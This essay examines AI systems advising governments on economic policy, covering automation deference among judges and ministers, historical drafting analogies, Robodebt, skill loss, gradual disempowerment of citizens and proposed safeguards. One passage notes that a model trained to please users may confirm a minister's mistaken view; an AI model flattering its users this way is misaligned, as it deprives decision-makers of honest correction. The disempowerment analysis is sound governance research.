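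But the small ministry is also less able to tell when the analysis is wrong. Suppose a model recommends collecting more income tax through employers, as rich countries do. In a country where most people farm or trade for themselves, the extra tax would fall on the few who have employers, such as civil servants and factory workers. An experienced local tax official would notice this at once, but an overworked ministry might have nobody free to read the plan closely. The mistake would come from an assumption about how people earn their living, which is harder to spot than an opinion.

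Poorer countries also have little to bargain with. Some have the minerals needed to make chips, but few can process them. These countries' data are scattered across agencies and dozens of languages. Malawi is unlikely to get a guarantee of access from Washington if the EU could not.

On the other hand, these countries have relied on foreign advisers for decades, and some of those advisers were also their creditors. An AI system, which is not a creditor, could give a small finance ministry a second opinion on an IMF programme within an hour. That opinion may be less independent than it seems, since models have probably learned much of their economics from IMF and World Bank publications. The system could still find an arithmetic error or an option that the lender left out.

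Testing foreign AI models together would cost poor countries less than building their own together. Most of their ministries will use the same few models, so one team of economists could test those models for a dozen governments, with questions about informal work, small farms and local languages. The governments would first have to agree on what counts as a good answer.

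## How advice could become control, and what would keep it accountable

A government could choose its AI adviser freely, test it well and run it on its own computers, and still lose control of policy to it. Ministers would keep all their legal powers, but effective authority would gradually move to the system.

Advice could become control in four steps. First, the AI's advice works well for a few years, and ministers find it hard to justify rejecting it. Second, officials come to treat its recommendations as the default and write their papers accordingly. Third, the economists who could check the advice leave, and the ministry doesn't replace them. Fourth, because other countries also use AI, stopping to reconsider looks like falling behind. There is some evidence for the first two steps, while the last two are mostly conjecture, though neither is far-fetched.

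### The price of saying no

Suppose an AI system has forecast revenue accurately for three years and now recommends a spending freeze. The finance minister is 60 percent sure that the freeze is a mistake. Wrongly following the advice would bring the minister 3 units of blame, since most people would have trusted the system, while wrongly overruling it would bring 10. The expected blame is then 1.8 (0.6 × 3) for following the advice and 4 (0.4 × 10) for overruling it. A minister who wants to avoid blame will approve the freeze, and will overrule the system only when at least 77 percent sure that it is wrong.

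*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models an extra penalty of this kind and finds that it keeps decision-makers from using what they know. For example, a judge may have good private reasons to think a defendant is harmless and still follow a recommendation to jail them.

Something like this seems to happen in American courts. Kentucky judges who set bail, the conditions for staying free before trial, could already see an algorithm's prediction of each defendant's risk. They then began to receive explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) found that a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. New information can't easily explain the change, because the judges already had the predictions. Albright's explanation is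 that when a released defendant is rearrested, the judge gets less blame for having followed a recommendation and more for having gone against one.

Elections can strengthen the effect. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed, so the judges were probably protecting themselves more than the public.

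But judges don't always follow recommendations. In one trial described in *Man and machine* (2026), they did so 70 percent of the time. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little effect on how many people judges jailed, although the tools clearly recommended jailing fewer. This is consistent with Albright's result, which concerns borderline cases.

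Nobody has measured the same effect in ministers. A judge makes hundreds of similar decisions, and a rearrest is easy to trace to one of them, whereas a minister makes fewer decisions and they are harder to judge. A minister may also win votes by rejecting advice from an unpopular AI system. The pressure to follow AI advice is probably strongest where forecasts have a public record and a mistake would be obvious, as with revenue forecasts.

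### When the draft becomes the decision

Ministers might also stop deciding for themselves because decisions reach them so well prepared. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) takes this idea from imperial China, where emperors kept the right to decide but repeatedly lost power to the officials who handled their documents.

In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister to hold all executive power himself. There were more documents than one person could answer, so secretaries began to attach a slip with a proposed reply to each one. The emperor could approve the draft in red ink or write a new reply. Approving a draft was much quicker than working through the case from the beginning, so in time the secretaries were in effect making the decisions.

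In another of Niu's cases, Tang dynasty palace eunuchs who carried urgent military documents gained the power to choose which ones the emperor saw first. A famine report that reached the emperor after he had approved a war could not affect his decision. Niu's remaining case comes from the earlier Qin court, where the chancellor Zhao Gao showed the emperor a deer and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer, and after that nobody dared to contradict him.

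Niu compares the secretaries to a language model that drafts memos, and the eunuchs to the search software that selects which documents the model reads. The comparison with Zhao Gao is looser. Training can reward a model for pleasing its users, so it may confirm a minister's mistaken view instead of correcting it. In that case the minister, like the Qin emperor, hears no disagreement, even though nobody has been imprisoned for disagreeing.

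AI systems have begun to draft official texts. In November 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councilman in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed that ChatGPT had written an entire ordinance that the council adopted, as *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) recounts. The US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to draft rules with AI, according to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026).

Most of this drafting is undisclosed. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a program to tell AI-written text from older human text. They ran it on written statements to the British parliament, which ministers mostly use to announce policy, and on motions in the Swedish parliament. In the first four months of 2026, it flagged at least one paragraph in 15 percent of the British statements. The figure for 2021, before ChatGPT existed,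 was 2 percent, which roughly indicates how often the program wrongly flags human writing. It classified 6.5 percent of the latest Swedish motions, each taken as a whole, as AI-written. None of the texts disclosed any use of AI.

Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, looked for similar traces in about 3,000 American and Chinese documents. They found none in the American sources closest to AI policy. In China, some of the strongest signs came from the internet regulator and the science ministry, which both make policy.

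These studies can't show whether the AI chose any policy, because an official may have settled the policy first and then asked a chatbot to improve the prose. Niu's argument requires ministers to approve AI drafts they would have rejected or changed if they had worked through the matter themselves, and there is no direct evidence of that yet.

### What Robodebt does and doesn't support

One of Niu's modern examples is Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. The Department of Human Services developed it, and the minister for social services put it forward for the 2015 budget, according to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

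The scheme relied on income averaging. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging would spread her earnings evenly over the year, at $1,000 a fortnight. She would appear to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits, and would receive a demand for money she didn't owe.

The Australian government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people under the Robodebt scheme, The New Daily (2023) reported. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and a settlement the next year was for $1.2 billion. The Albanese Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the royal commission's description of the scheme as "neither fair nor legal".

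Niu argues that the automated system made debts so hard to challenge that the cabinet did not learn of the suffering. Niu also claims, though this is a guess, that a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints much earlier. This account leaves out that the cabinet was already poorly informed before the system sent any letters. The commission found that the proposal sent to ministers was "likely to mislead" because it mentioned neither income averaging nor the need to change the law (quoted in InQueensland, 2023). The social services department had earlier advised that the law would have to change. According to Region, Commissioner Catherine Holmes concluded that Scott Morrison, then the minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why that advice had disappeared.

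People wrote the Robodebt proposal, and income averaging is simple arithmetic that needs no AI. The case is therefore good evidence that whoever drafts a proposal can steer a cabinet, but not that an AI system would do so more than officials do.

Niu also presents statistics on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. When a country's online public services score rose by 0.1 on a United Nations index that runs from 0 to 1, the chance that a public database recorded any AI failure there the following year fell by about 10 percentage points. Niu reads this as a sign that efficient administrations may absorb failures before the public hears of them, but concedes that these countries may instead have become safer. With only 80 observations, the pattern could also be chance. The database covers AI failures of every kind, including those of private companies, so the pattern is at best indirect evidence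 about advice to ministers.

### If the people who could check it leave

A minister can reject an AI's budget only if somebody can write another one. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that organisations which replace staff with AI save money immediately but don't notice the loss of skill until something goes wrong. A ministry with 40 tax economists that lost a tenth of them each year and hired nobody would have 19 left after seven years. Rebuilding the team would be slow, because new economists need years to become senior ones.

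Skills may disappear before AI can do the work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people and firms have little reason to invest in abilities they expect machines to take over. A student who thinks AI will soon write budgets may not specialise in public finance.

In the simulation in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026), officials permanently lose the capacity to contest AI decisions within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if there are formal ways to contest them. The simulation uses no data from any ministry, so these figures reflect only its assumptions. No study seems to have followed a finance ministry over several years to see whether its economists get worse at working without AI, although a ministry could run one quite cheaply.

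### Would a cautious country fall behind?

According to the argument from competition, even a government that sees the danger can't stop delegating decisions to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes companies and armies that hand more and more decisions to AI because those that refuse lose to their rivals. In this scenario, each gain in speed makes human review look slower. Eventually essential systems can't run without AI, and people have forgotten how to run them. Authority passes to AI through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", without anyone seizing power.

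They offer no data for this argument, and their examples fit some economic decisions better than others. An army that reacts too slowly may lose a battle the same day, but a country that takes an extra month over its budget loses very little, and may benefit if it avoids a bad tax reform. The argument is stronger for a currency crisis, when traders using AI could move money out of a country within minutes and a central bank might not have time for a committee meeting.

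Governments can also be slow to act on a useful tool's findings. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a field evaluation of software that helped a tax department find fraudulent firms. Inspections confirmed that some of the firms it flagged didn't exist, but the department still acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up.

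However, leaders may hurry because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that delay is harmful. The British chancellor's call to outpace other major economies in adopting AI is evidence of this belief.

### States that don't need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that elections are only part of the reason governments serve their people. Governments also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which gave rulers a reason to educate the population and extend political rights. If AI does most of the work, it will also generate most of the tax revenue, and governments will have less reason to do either.

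They draw a comparison with states that depend on oil revenue. Such a government needs much less tax from its citizens and can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effect. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could replace the police officers and soldiers who might refuse an order to shoot at protesters.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) repeats the comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Gulf governments have spent heavily on their citizens' jobs, housing and healthcare while giving them little say in government. This makes the comparison more relevant to self-determination, because people could lose political power to an AI-funded state without becoming poorer.

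Norway is a counterexample because it earns a great deal from oil and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. But it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Existing democracies may therefore also be able to receive AI revenue and stay democratic, especially if they decide who controls it before it arrives. The risk is greater for countries with weak parliaments.

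Kulveit and colleagues describe what would follow if labour's share of national income fell towards zero. That hasn't happened yet. By their figures, labour has received about 60 percent of US national income for over a century. The problem also doesn't depend on AI advice, since a government could write its budgets without AI and still live on taxes from AI companies. But the two could reinforce each other, because a minister who doesn't need voters' taxes has less reason to resist a plan that neglects voters.

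Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes every feedback that makes matters worse and none that would slow the slide towards disaster. Its citizens offer no meaningful opposition, whereas people in real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, often before a technology has had its full effect. In Albania, for example, the opposition took a virtual minister to court before the minister had awarded any contracts.

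*Gradual Disempowerment* considers whether people would notice and resist. It argues that companies profiting from AI would use their money to influence governments and public opinion, and that AI surveillance could stop protests before they grew. That is possible, but the argument assumes that the same companies and governments want the same thing for decades. Jedlička's objection is persuasive where AI is visible, but less so for advice on depreciation rules or bank capital, which few people would think to protest.

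### The case that control could improve

Defenders of AI advice can point out that ministers have never been able to check most of what they sign. The Ming emperors depended on secretaries, and Australia's cabinet depended on officials who left out the crucial facts. If a minister signs a thousand documents a year and reads a hundred properly, having AI rather than people write the other nine hundred doesn't obviously reduce the minister's control.

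AI advice might even increase accountability. The Robodebt commission needed 303 hours of hearings and 115 witnesses to find out who had known what. If an AI system had drafted the proposal and the department had kept every version, an investigator might have found the missing legal advice in an afternoon. A ministry can also run the same question again with one fact changed, to see whether the recommendation depends on it, which wouldn't work as well with an official, who would remember the earlier question.

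The log records only what a system wrote, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. A minister can also make the important decision by phone and consult the AI afterwards for the record.

Parliaments could gain even more from AI than ministers, because they have so little expert help now. A finance ministry may have hundreds of economists, while an opposition spokesperson may have two assistants. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) proposes an AI tool that would summarise everything a national assembly publishes, and others that would help citizens follow the executive's decisions and evaluate policies. If such tools were built, one opposition member could find out overnight how a change on page 300 of a budget affects tenants, and ask about it in the morning. The government would have the same tools and better data, so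 it would keep some of its advantage.

### Seven safeguards

The usual safeguard is to require a human to make the final decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) explains why this often fails. Police officers whose job was to oversee an algorithm have followed its incorrect advice. American judges regularly overrule algorithms, but usually make the outcome worse. A better safeguard has to change what ministers see, the risks they face or the alternatives they have. Seven proposals aim to do this, but most are only partly in place.

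| Safeguard | Closest thing in law or practice in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Objective set by the legislature | Legal mandates for central banks; none known for an AI economic adviser |
| Published prompts and advice | Lists of AI uses in the United States and agency statements in Australia |
| Competing models | Several forecasts at the European Central Bank, as a matter of practice |
| Written reasons for accepting and rejecting | None known for AI advice |
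| Expiry dates | Common in ordinary laws; none known for AI advice |
| Retained human expertise | Ministries still employ economists, but no known law makes them able to work without AI |
| AI advice for the opposition | Parliamentary budget offices in some countries, staffed by people |

If the legislature sets the objective by law, a minister or supplier can't quietly change whose gains count. But a measurable goal is usually a stand-in for the real one. Niu cites an American health algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to measure how much care they needed, and so gave too low a priority to Black patients who were sicker than their costs suggested. A coalition may also agree only on a vague goal, such as "fair and sustainable growth", which leaves whoever writes the prompt to decide what it means.

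A rule that governments must publish their prompts and the AI's advice stops a leader from quoting only the favourable answer, and lets critics ask the same question again. Some advice, such as a plan to devalue the currency, would have to stay secret for a time. The rule fails if ministers consult the AI on a private phone, or ask twenty times and publish only the last answer.

Existing disclosure rules require much less. US agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses. Atkinson and O'Bryan note that the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and national security uses are exempt, and that auditors have found inventories incomplete or inaccurate. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026) shows that the statements Australian agencies publish can mention AI's use in policy and legal work. Neither system is designed to reveal what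 an AI recommended. Non-binding British government guidance advises officials to label AI-generated content where possible, and the Inter-Parliamentary Union gives parliaments similar advice, which is also non-binding.

If a government consults competing models, one supplier's mistake is less likely to decide the budget. But models can share a mistake, and a minister can shop around for the answer that suits. Niu suggests requiring a critique of each important recommendation and recording how officials settled the disagreement. The record would make shopping around more embarrassing. This procedure would achieve little if the same model wrote both the recommendation and the critique, and officials always sided with the recommendation.

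Requiring written reasons would help most with the problem of blame. In the example of the spending freeze, the minister had to be 77 percent sure the AI was wrong before overruling it, because wrongly following it brought only 3 units of blame, while wrongly overruling it brought 10. If ministers had to sign their own reasons for accepting advice, wrongly following it might bring 10 as well. They would then overrule the AI whenever they thought it more likely wrong than right. Requiring reasons only for rejecting advice would make the imbalance worse. The American bill of 2015 was close to this, since it would have made the Federal Reserve justify every departure from a formula.

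The obvious way around the rule is to have the AI write the reasons. Questions from a parliamentary committee would expose some ministers who did this, and a court could insist, as Albania's has, that the official remains responsible. Ministers also need the facts before they can give honest reasons. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that every new policy proposal include a statement of whether it needs a change in the law, and that any legal advice on the point go to the cabinet with it. Niu similarly proposes a list of the documents that an AI system found but left out, with a short explanation for each. For Robodebt, such a list might have included the old legal advice.

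An expiry date prevents a temporary arrangement from becoming permanent through neglect. A law might let an AI system set fuel prices by default for three years, after which ministers would set them again unless parliament renewed the law. But renewal can become a formality. Britain's income tax expires every April, and parliament has renewed it every year for well over a century. If the ministry has lost the people who used to set fuel prices, parliament will have little choice but to renew the law.

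So an expiry date works only if the ministry keeps enough expertise to take the job back. Sahoo proposes protected budgets for long-term work and a rule that people must deliberate on the most important decisions themselves, even if this is slower. A ministry could also draft one part of its budget without AI each year, for practice and to compare the results. In a tight year, that exercise would be among the first things a finance minister cut. Expertise is also useless if it doesn't reach the people who decide. Australia's officials knew that Robodebt needed a new law, but the proposal to cabinet left this out.

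The opposition has a motive to find mistakes in the government's plan, and AI advice would help it find them. Australia already has a Parliamentary Budget Office that works out the cost of policies for members of parliament from any party. An AI version could test the government's plan against other objectives and draft a complete alternative. But if ministers keep the tax data and the full prompts to themselves, the opposition will be checking a different calculation. A law could give both sides the same model, data and prompts some weeks before the budget vote. Governments with a safe majority have little reason to pass such a law, so its best chance may come shortly before an election that either side could lose.
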